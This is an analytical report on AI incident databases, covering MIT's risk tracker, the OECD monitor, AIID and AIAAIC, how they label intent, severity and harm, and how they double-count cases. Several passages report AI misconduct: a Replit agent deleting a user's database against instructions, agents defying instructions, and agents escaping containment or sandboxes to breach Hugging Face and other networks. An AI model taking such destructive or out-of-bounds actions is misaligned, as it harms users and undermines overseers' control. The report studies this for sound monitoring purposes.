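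A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is harder to label. In the taxonomy's examples, deliberately programmed bias is intentional and bias from incomplete training data is unintentional. But a company might learn of the bias from an internal test and keep the tool because it saves money. The company doesn't want to reject women but expects to, so the outcome is intentional under the taxonomy's definition. News reports seldom reveal what a company knew. Cause and timing are no easier to label. The cause is "human" if the developer's choice of data is to blame and "AI" if the system's decisions are. The timing is unclear because the bias arose before deployment but the rejections came after it.

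Suppose an agent deletes files its user told it to keep. The deletion is unintentional if intent is judged by the user's goal, because the outcome is unexpected. If intent is judged by the agent's goal, the label depends on why the agent deleted the files. The deletion was intentional if the agent wiped the folder to free up disk space for its task, since losing the files was an expected outcome of pursuing that goal. It was unintentional if the agent got the folder's name wrong. The domain taxonomy makes a similar distinction between the subdomains "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "lack of capability or robustness".

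The "unintentional" label on the Replit deletion makes sense if it refers to Lemkin's goal. Judging the agent's goal would require its prompts and logs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes are inadequate for understanding what went wrong with agents, and that structured information such as user prompts would help.

### What "other" covers

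"Other" is the obvious label when the intent is unknown, but it also covers risks that can arise both intentionally and unintentionally. The taxonomy has no "not applicable" value for harms that build up from thousands of separate uses with no single goal behind them. A labeller has to label these "unintentional" or "other", so "other" can mix cases where intent is unknown with cases where it doesn't apply.

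This hardly affects the counts, because the model used "other" for only 12 of the 988 incidents. A bigger problem is that the remaining 976 may include many incidents whose intent is unknown. CSET's annotators, working with the first codebook, marked intent as unclear in 24 of 100 incidents, and in a 2025 version of the Risk Repository, 31% of the risks had "other" as their intent. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the material and the questions were different, but news reports are unlikely to make intent clear 99% of the time. The model probably labels some incidents as intentional or unintentional when a careful person would not.

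Some findings hold up despite this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The intent label is most reliable for cases like fraud. Both proportions probably did rise among the incidents in the database, though this may partly reflect which stories journalists chose to cover.

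### The severity scale

Mylius added severity scores because MIT's domains describe types of risk, while policymakers also want to know about deaths and financial losses. The original scale ran from 0 to 10. Since June 2025 it has run from 1 to 5, over ten types of harm based on CSET's. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, printed the definitions for a survey of experts. Four of the ten types are shown here:

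| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
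| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The remaining types are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; toxic or malicious content; violations of human and civil rights; and harm to democratic norms. Property damage has the same dollar bands as financial loss, including the gap between levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

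The scale is easier to apply to harms that can be counted. The differential treatment category has no numbers, and two raters could easily disagree about whether discrimination is "systemic" (2) or "institutionalized" (3). When Mylius spot-checked the tool in early 2025, its severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, most often in qualitative categories like this one. The scale has since switched to five levels, which makes a two-point error more serious.

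By December 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* had grown to 13 types, with the addition of epistemic harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and psychological harm, which CSET had dropped. Its "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a 1 for physical harm can mean either a bruise or no reported injury.

### Scoring one incident

In the ten-type version, each type of harm gets three scores, for a total of 30 per incident. The Lorenz zonoid study calls the three scores pathways. Direct severity covers harm that the sources link directly to the incident, and indirect severity covers secondary harm that followed from it. Inferred severity is the model's estimate of further harm, based on the information in the record.

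The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (Incident 101) is a good test because it caused several kinds of harm. The illustrative scores below apply the published scale to the facts already given. They are not the tracker's own ratings.

| Harm type | Direct | Indirect | Inferred | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 | 1 | 2 | No injuries reported, but the strain probably made some parents ill |
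| Infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Property | 1 | 1 | 1 | None reported |
| Financial | 3 | 3 | 3 | Thousands of families lost money and then fell into debt, and redress is costly too |
| Environmental | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Toxic or malicious content | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Differential treatment | 3 | 1 | 1 | A national authority's model treated a second nationality as a risk factor |
| Human and civil rights | 3 | 3 | 1 | False accusations of fraud, then children in foster care |
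| Democratic norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | No interference with elections |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 1 | No breach reported |

Even for a national scandal, 23 of the 30 scores are 1. Some of the other seven could easily change. Direct financial loss becomes a 4 if the total passed $100 million, or a little over $10,000 for each of 10,000 families. The thresholds apply to the whole incident, so the score also depends on the editors' decision to keep the scandal in one record. If they had opened a record for each family, most of the same losses would score 1 or 2.

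Because the scale rates only consequences, the Replit deletion would get a 1 on almost everything.

### The June 2026 validation

MIT tested the labels on ten incidents. It chose one from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains: discrimination, malicious actors and system safety. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research followed the same instructions as the models and relied only on the reports. MIT then compared eight models' labels with the reviewers' consensus. Four of the models were from Anthropic: Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5.

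The baseline was how well the two reviewers had agreed with each other before discussion. On severity their QWK was only 0.31, and on the risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, it was 0.56. With the original instructions, the models compared with that baseline as follows:

| Label | Ratings | Measure | Models' agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 100 | QWK | Several models at or above the baseline, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest above it |
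| EU risk level | 10 | QWK | Well below the baseline; four of the eight models scored below zero |
| Cause | 30 | Exact match | All eight comfortably above the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most near the baseline, only Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above it |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Some models about 10 percentage points below the baseline, which is one incident |

Severity was the less reliable of the two ordered labels when people assigned them, and the EU risk level was the least reliable label when models did. The low QWK for severity may be partly due to the quirk described earlier, because most of those 100 ratings were probably 1s.

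MIT then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning about EU risk levels and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the baseline on all five labels. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. But MIT developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the result may not hold for new incidents. MIT plans to set aside separate incidents for testing.

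The human baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds. Suppose the two reviewers' first answers each match the eventual consensus on eight of the ten incidents, but they miss different ones, so they agree with each other on only six. A model that matches the consensus on seven would beat the baseline despite doing worse than either reviewer. Comparing each reviewer's first answers with the consensus would be fairer, although it would slightly overstate the reviewers' accuracy because they wrote the consensus.

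The study doesn't report agreement on intent separately. Its figure for cause combines entity, intent and timing, and timing is nearly always the same. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists 958 of the 988 incidents as "post-deployment", so a model that always gave that answer for timing would get almost a third of the causal ratings right. Good agreement on cause is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on intent, which is the hardest of the three labels to apply.

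Mengesha and colleagues ran another small test on AIID records, comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku with human raters on two questions, one about injuries from autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots. The model and one rater agreed perfectly on the chatbot question. The team suspected that the rater had seen the model's labels, so they don't rely on that result. They ran one model once, and they recommend at least five raters per topic, a second model and a second run. Neither test is large enough to establish how reliable the tracker's labels are.

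### Why the scores do not add up

The severity levels only rank incidents, so adding or averaging the scores is not a reliable way to see whether AI harm is growing. Five incidents in which nobody was hurt have physical harm scores that add up to 5, the same as one incident that kills more than a million people. One incident of each kind would average 3, the same as two incidents with one death each.

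Scores are also hard to compare across harm types. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, and under the published thresholds a 3 can mean a $1 million loss or a death. The tracker still lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, so a filter for level 4 and above includes both a data breach affecting two million people and a disaster that kills hundreds. Counting the incidents at each level separately for each harm type avoids these problems, but gives no single total.

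The Lorenz zonoid study tries to summarise the scores without adding them up. Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unevenly a population shares its income, and the Gini index turns the curve into a number. A zonoid extends the idea to several variables at once. The study takes all 30 severity columns for 1,498 incidents, which makes 44,940 scores. For each harm type it builds a table with a row for each of the five levels and a column for each of the three pathways, and each cell holds the number of incidents with that score. It then measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the rows. The simpler of its two main indices is:

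$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\frac{(a_{is}-a_{js})^2}{\bar{a}_s^2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of levels (5), *d* is the number of pathways (3), *a*<sub>is</sub> is the number of incidents at level *i* on pathway *s*, and *ā*<sub>s</sub> is the average number of incidents per level on pathway *s*. The index would be 0 if every level had the same number of incidents and 0.462 if every incident were at the same level.

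Environmental harm ranks highest at 0.461, followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical harm (0.438) and democratic norms (0.420). Malicious content ranks lowest at 0.359. The study suggests that the top categories "may warrant closer examination" when people set priorities.

This does not follow for environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* notes that only one incident has ever scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. The index is close to its maximum because nearly every incident is at level 1, which usually means that nothing happened to the environment. The formula also ignores the order of the levels, to avoid assuming equal steps between them. It counts only how many incidents share a level, so the result would be the same if all of them were catastrophic.

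The study warns that a high value does not mean greater severity, but its preliminary analysis does account for the order of the severity levels. It applies the severity measure from *AI Harmonics*, which rises as more incidents reach the upper levels, to each pathway separately. On direct harm, malicious content ranks first (0.359) and environmental harm last (0.250), the reverse of their places in the main ranking. The preliminary analysis is more useful for setting priorities.

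The main analysis also makes three assumptions about the data. It treats a score of 0 as no harm and discards it but counts a 1 as harm, although a 1 can also mean no harm. It gives harm inferred by the model the same weight as reported harm. Finally, it assumes that the model's scores are correct, but some are doubtful. Ten incidents have a 5 for direct financial loss, which by the published thresholds means at least $100 billion each. Ten losses of that size are hard to believe, even though a stock-market plunge can cause a paper loss that large.

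### A model can only score what the reports say

A better model would fix some of these errors, but it would still rely on the same news stories. If a lawsuit blames a chatbot for a death, the model has to decide whether to score that as a 3 for physical harm, and the severity score doesn't show that the link is disputed. Users who check the separate confidence rating may see a warning.

MIT's validation could not detect mistakes in the reports, because the reviewers had to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. The reports also omit some facts. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the coverage names Meta but not the tool used to make the scam. Mylius pointed out in the same article that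 some harms, such as the erosion of privacy and other rights, look minor in any single incident but are serious when added together. The tracker rates each incident separately, so it can give every one a severity score of 1 even when their combined harm is serious.

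## The OECD's incidents, hazards and reporting criteria

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", and explains that this wording lets an accumulation of smaller incidents count as a serious one. It doesn't specify how many incidents that takes or who should add them up.

### Five terms in a grid

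The OECD's five terms depend on whether the harm has happened and how bad it is or would be.

| | Harm | Serious harm | Disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realised** | Incident | Serious incident | Disaster |
| **Potential** | Hazard | Serious hazard | Serious hazard |

The terms are nested, so every disaster is also a serious incident and every serious incident is also an incident. The OECD has no separate term for a potential disaster.

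The OECD counts near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID treats them as incidents and CSET as issues. The hazard category also covers risks in a system's design, training or operating context, provided they "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The definition sets no minimum probability, so a car narrowly missing someone and a flaw in an unbuilt product can both count as hazards.

### Four classes of harm

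An event counts as an incident only if it leads to at least one of four classes of harm. The third column shows how Perset and Aranda classify some harms that the definitions don't name.

| Class | Threshold for "serious" | Also includes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Injury or harm to people's health | Death or serious harm to health | Psychological harm |
| (b) Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious *and irreversible* disruption | Disruption of elections, in countries that treat them as critical infrastructure |
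| (c) Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach | Damage to a person's reputation, hate speech, misinformation |
| (d) Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm | Financial loss, damage to an organisation's reputation, harm to democracy in other countries |

Societal harm has no class of its own. A deepfake campaign against an election could fall under (b) in one country and (d) in another, and under (c) in both because it spreads disinformation. Comparing countries by class would therefore be unwise.

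The word "irreversible" also has odd results. If an AI fault shuts down a regional power grid for a week and engineers then restore it, the outage isn't serious under (b), although it could still qualify under (a) if somebody died. The OECD took this wording from the draft EU AI Act and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

The AI system's "development, use or malfunction" must "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm. Development counts because training a model on copyrighted text might break the law before anyone uses the model. Use includes misuse, whether deliberate or not.

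The OECD's later reporting framework most clearly explains what "indirectly" means. It classes an AI system's involvement as direct when the system malfunctions, plays a supporting role or fails to act, and as indirect when people misuse it, rely on it too much or make mistakes. On this reading, the distinction depends more on who or what went wrong than on how many steps separate the system from the harm. A voice-cloning fraud, for example, is an incident because someone misused the software, even if it worked perfectly.

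In one of the framework's examples, a self-driving car detects a collision ahead and tries to change lanes, but the driver, unaware of the collision, prevents the lane change. If the car then crashes, the OECD can count the crash as an AI incident even though the system was right. The AIID's editors would ask whether the crash would have happened without the system, and might well leave it out.

### The 29 criteria

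In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned these definitions into a form that any country could adopt. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AIID, AIM, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems and its product recall portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and harm type. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. A valid report could therefore describe a chatbot's dangerous medical advice without naming the chatbot. Readers might then be able to tell only from the supporting material that another report concerns the same event.

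The criteria that matter most for classification are these:

| Criterion | Options, besides "other" | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hazard; serious hazard; incident; serious incident; disaster | Yes |
| Harm type | Physical; psychological; environmental; economic (including property); reputational; rights; public interest (including critical infrastructure) | Yes |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause; contributing factor; failure to act; human error; overreliance and intentional misuse; breach of the law | Yes |
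| Quantity of harm | Economic losses; death; injury; number of affected stakeholders; compensation | No |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; children; workers; trade unions; business; government; civil society; general public | No |
| Unintended or wrongful use | A checkbox with a short explanation | No |

The severity options put the five terms from the grid in one list, so they have no single order. A serious hazard might be a fault that nearly killed hundreds of people, and an incident might be a scraped elbow, so it isn't obvious which should rank higher. Quadratic weighted kappa requires an ordered scale, so anyone using it to test agreement on this field would first have to split the field into two questions. Submitters can also tick more than one level.

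The harm types don't match the four classes. Psychological harm is a separate type, and damage to a community's social fabric falls under "public interest".

#### Cause and intent

Submitters can tick several boxes for how the system was linked to the incident, and should explain each choice. A single box for human error covers developers who train a model on flawed data, operators who configure a system badly and users who misread its output. Knowing which of these happened is useful for preventing a repeat, but that appears only in the explanation.

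The same problem is worse for the "overreliance and intentional misuse" checkbox, which covers both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The framework's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestion, and its example of intentional misuse is using a facial-recognition system built for security to surveil people without their consent. The separate checkbox for "unintended/wrongful" use doesn't reliably distinguish these cases either, since an honest mistake can be an unintended use.

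The criteria include no direct question about whether anyone meant the harm, and no question about whether the AI system knowingly acted against its instructions. After the Replit deletion, Lemkin might have ticked "direct cause" because the agent deleted the data, while Replit might have ticked "human error" because it had not separated development databases from live ones. Both answers are defensible. A researcher studying the agent's behaviour would learn more from two optional criteria, which cover how autonomous the system was and how to reproduce the incident.

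#### Missing information

The form has no standard "unknown" option. Submitters can leave optional questions blank, but an unticked checkbox may mean that the answer is no, that the submitter didn't know, or that they didn't get that far. CSET's second codebook handles this better because it includes a "maybe" option and requires notes for unclear cases.

The form also does not record whether a harm is alleged or established. The closest field is a mandatory question about the submitter, who may be a regulator, a user, an affected person or an employee of the developer. The answer helps readers judge a claim, although an employee may have both the best information and the strongest reason to play down the incident. Perset and colleagues expect some countries to want further guidelines on causes for parties with privileged access.

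### How AIM builds a record

AIM fills in many of the same fields without a human submitter. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process as follows in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves those with AI-related tags, about 1,000 events a day.
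2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles too, this time from their text. If the articles point to a different label, the most common one wins. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
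4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and assigns the tags, using three articles from different outlets. AIM favours outlets that rank highly in their own country.
5. AIM finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The vote in step 3 guards against a misleading summary, but it counts articles without weighing their evidence, so two outlets that repeat a rumour can outvote one that has checked it.

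AIM generates the summary and tags when it adds a record. If the first reports are wrong, later corrections may not reach the entry. This may be why the Replit entry mentions "permanent data loss", though the model could also have summarized an accurate article incorrectly.

The OECD warns that articles published after the first four days are likely to end up as a separate event. Its methodology page has no figure for how often the labels match a person's judgement, so AIM's reliability is harder to assess than the reliability of MIT's tracker, which has had a small test.

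### Incident or hazard?

Each entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes the model's explanation of the label. The explanations on the front page at the start of December 2026 show how the model applies the definitions.

Some cases are easy to classify. A state trooper in Indiana allegedly used an AI licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. This is an incident because the alleged misuse had already occurred. A warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyberattacks is a hazard because no harm had followed.

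The model is less consistent when the harm is uncertain. Parents in eight American states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools harm pupils' education and well-being. The model classified this as an "incident" because it involved "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". When the Bangladesh Army warned that AI-generated falsehoods about it were circulating, the model classified the event as a "hazard" because the article did not confirm any harm. In both cases the AI system was already in use and the harm was unproven. The OECD has no label for alleged harm, so the model has to treat it as either realised or potential.

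It also labelled a laboratory test as an incident. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 models, with safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network in Britain. These conditions appear in the labelling model's reasons, which still include the conclusion that the test "demonstrates realized harm". The entry combines the test with an unrelated AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks, which also has its own entry on the same page.

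The hazard category is even broader. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) is classed as a hazard because losing access to the model might weaken South Korea's cyber defences. This risk comes from not having an AI system, so it is hard to fit under "development, use or malfunction". AIM's other hazards include a plan to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that asset prices will collapse. Anyone looking for near misses has to separate them from entries like these.

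### One record for 300 cases

AIM's entry of 29 August 2026 shows what can happen when the news is about a number. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects reports of AI systems acting against people's instructions, had counted over 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) was among the stories that covered the findings. AIM turned the coverage into a single record, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*:

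| Field | AIM's entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Incident |
| Harm types | Public interest; psychological |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; general public |
| Industries | Digital security; government, security and defence |
| AI system tasks | Interaction support/chatbots; content generation |

The summary preserves the figure of 300, but searches and charts show one incident, in August instead of July. The single set of tags cannot show which systems were involved in each case, who was affected, or how many cases meet the OECD's own definition of an incident. An agent ignoring an instruction without causing damage would be a hazard at most, while an agent deleting somebody's files would be an incident.

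Even the harm-type tags are questionable. They don't include "physical", although the model's reasons mention "injury to persons via cyberattacks". They do include "psychological", but the reasons describe no psychological harm.

The mention of cyberattacks may have come from background material in the news coverage. Герцен's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* ("Loss of control" over AI, 2026), a story in the Russian magazine *Profil*, combined the Observatory's figures with an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a repository of AI tools, and with hacking campaigns against people. If AIM's model processed similar articles, its label may be based partly on events that already had records.

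The Hugging Face breach had at least three by then:

- On 25 July, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) described an attack from 11 to 13 July that the agent had "directly caused".
- On 31 July, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covered the breach again, along with one at another company, Modal. Its summary reports both breaches, but its reasons state that "no direct harm has occurred yet".
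- On 10 August, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) included it with cases involving Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

These records are six and ten days apart, longer than the four-day window. Each later story added something new, such as an investigation or another company's cases, so it was probably too different to be flagged as a duplicate. An OECD entry of 14 September on OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped controls may have counted the breach again.

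Like the August record, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), from March, combines many cases in one record, in this instance nearly 700 from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The two records together cover about 1,000 cases, while a single breach has at least three records. By the end of August, the Observatory's total for 2026 had passed 1,600, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Anyone using AIM to measure how often agents defy instructions would mostly be counting how often the press returned to the subject.

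Sidhu and colleagues list defining an incident's boundaries and counting repeated failures among the field's open problems. AIM could still make two simple improvements by adding a field to each record for the number of events it covers and linking follow-up stories to earlier records even after four days.

### AIM beside an edited database

An AIID editor would probably have handled the August coverage differently. Under the 2026 guide, a statistic without identifiable events is an issue, while the Hugging Face breach would have one record to which editors could attach later reports. Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases in spring 2026:

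| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Clusters of news articles from Event Registry | 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors |
| Selection | Language models | Human editors |
| Size | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |

By the start of December, AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. That is roughly 5,000 more than in spring, or over 20 a day, though some of the additions may be older events. The methodology page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incident IDs in May, June and July, fewer than two a day.

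AIM splits some stories into several entries and includes many warnings, so its larger size doesn't mean it has found ten times as many events as AIID. But it does find events that AIID's volunteers might miss. Its entries for 1 December alone include cases from South Korea, Egypt and Bangladesh. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some search actively and use translation tools.

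Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its record in either database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases got through each filter, only one in 64 would be recorded. Because of this underreporting, Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Their reasoning holds for broad categories, but not for a narrow one like agent escapes, where a few duplicates can change the trend.

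AIM adds a bias by relying on popular outlets to find and describe events. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it accurately calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, without treating the counts as rates of harm.

According to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Using a share corrects for growth in AI coverage, but not for growth in AI use. The share would fall if AI systems became safer, but also if newspapers printed more stories about new products.

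## AIAAIC and rate-based monitoring: recording harm spread across society

Diffuse harm falls on many people or builds up over many events. It may never make the news because each share of it is too small for anyone to report as an incident.

Loss of trust in news is one example. A fake article written by a language model may fool a few hundred readers, and an editor could record that. But if thousands of such articles lead people to doubt accurate reporting too, the harm has no date and no identifiable victim. Small errors in automated decisions are another example. Suppose a program that checks a million benefit claims a year underpays 2% of them by $60. That costs 20,000 people $1.2 million, but few of them will contact a lawyer or a journalist over $60. MIT acknowledges that its severity scale also misses harm that builds up across many events, such as workers losing their jobs to AI.

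Databases built on news reports are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harm than harm spread across society. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking reply from an American chatbot, which goes viral and will probably be recorded, with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. In the second case, no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

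The same bias affects research that pools several databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that slow harms to children, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted in its data. It also found no accounts from children themselves, only from journalists, litigants, regulators and other third parties.

### What AIAAIC records

Sidhu and colleagues report that AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, involves a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and "causes or potentially causes harm". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the definition that did not mention harm, so a harmless disruption could have qualified.

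The definition excludes most diffuse harm because an incident has to be sudden, but AIAAIC also records *issues*. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, describes the repository's scope as incidents, controversies and systemic risks. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, and notes the repository's emphasis on broader effects such as job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository had more than 2,200 entries by October 2026. AIAAIC's annotations cover sector, technology, purpose and the effects on individuals, society, the environment and the system's provider.

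AIAAIC's separate harm taxonomy comes from Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms:

| Type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, harassment, over-reliance |
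| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings, monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Loss of benefits, discrimination, loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Information degradation, job losses, chilling effect |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, power concentration |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, excessive water consumption |

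The last three types mostly concern harm to society or the environment as a whole, and they contain 30 of the 69 specific harms. The taxonomy covers both opening examples, with underpaid claimants under loss of benefits and people losing trust in accurate information under "information degradation".

The taxonomy lists some harms twice, once for individuals and once for society. If a system damages one person's health, an annotator chooses "personal health deterioration". If it affects many people, "damage to public health" probably applies as well. Annotators can choose as many harms as they find.

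### How volunteers built and tested the taxonomy

More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and began work in June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed existing taxonomies and human-rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft taxonomy. They then tested the draft in nine rounds between February and April 2024, making over 1,000 annotations of 39 real incidents and revising definitions that had caused disagreement.

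Abercrombie and colleagues' annotation tool measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, corrects for chance, but which works for any number of raters. They expected alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved, but they published no value for it. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. Its intended users include journalists and campaigners, who will probably apply a definition they have just read less consistently than people who have spent months discussing it.

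Annotators mark a harm as actual if the sources "explicitly state that the harm has occurred", and as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. The rule doesn't specify whether a plaintiff's allegation counts as such a statement, so "actual" can include harm that is only alleged.

The rule also works poorly for diffuse harm. Few articles will state outright that AI has concentrated economic power, so annotators will tend to mark that harm "potential" even if it has already happened. Some definitions add to the problem by including potential harm. "Pollution", for example, covers "actual or potential pollution", so an annotator could mark it actual before anything has been polluted.

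### Concerns and events in one list

An incident usually has a date, a place and a victim, but an issue may represent millions of cases or none. Adding incidents and issues together gives 1,420 entries for September 2024, but it is unclear what that total means. The number of issues also does not show whether a harm is growing, because a concern about data centres' water use can remain one entry for years while consumption multiplies. Excluding issues makes the count more meaningful but leaves out most of the harm that is spread across society.

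Researchers who cite the repository can easily miss the distinction between incidents and issues. Golpayegani and colleagues call all of its more than 2,200 entries "incidents", though the figure probably includes issues. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out a similar mistake in the International AI Safety Report, which cited AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. The institute warns that confusing future threats with present harms can lead companies to neglect the present harms.

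The AI Incident Database (AIID) records issues separately from incidents, so its incident count doesn't mix the two. But it has defined an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected", which puts future harm in the same category as harm that is already happening unnoticed. AIAAIC is still useful for finding out which diffuse harms people are worried about, but its number of entries doesn't measure how common those harms are.

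### People harmed by systems they never used

Researchers have also used AIAAIC's records to study who gets hurt. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined these records with the AIID's and selected 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand, noting up to two harms and up to two affected groups.

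Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Autonomy harms such as impersonation were the most common category, and in all but one case they fell on people or organisations other than the user. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes. Li and colleagues argue that harm to non-users weakens accountability, because the people who benefit from generative AI take on few of its risks.

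The study also identified "overburdening ecosystems", a diffuse harm missing from earlier taxonomies. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they stopped accepting work online. One bad story takes up a few minutes of an editor's time, but thousands of them can close a magazine to new writers. The harm entered the databases because each halt in submissions was an event that journalists could report.

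An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite pattern, with most harm falling on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, and a study of speech generators supports their explanation. The earlier study's use of language models to classify incidents may also have contributed to the difference.

Both studies depend on what gets reported. Li and colleagues suggest that some slow harms, such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may mainly affect users. Databases rarely record such cases, so users' true share of harm could be larger than their share in the 499 incidents. The coders also assumed the worst when facts were missing, so their figures include some harm that may not have happened. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision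 had been wrong.

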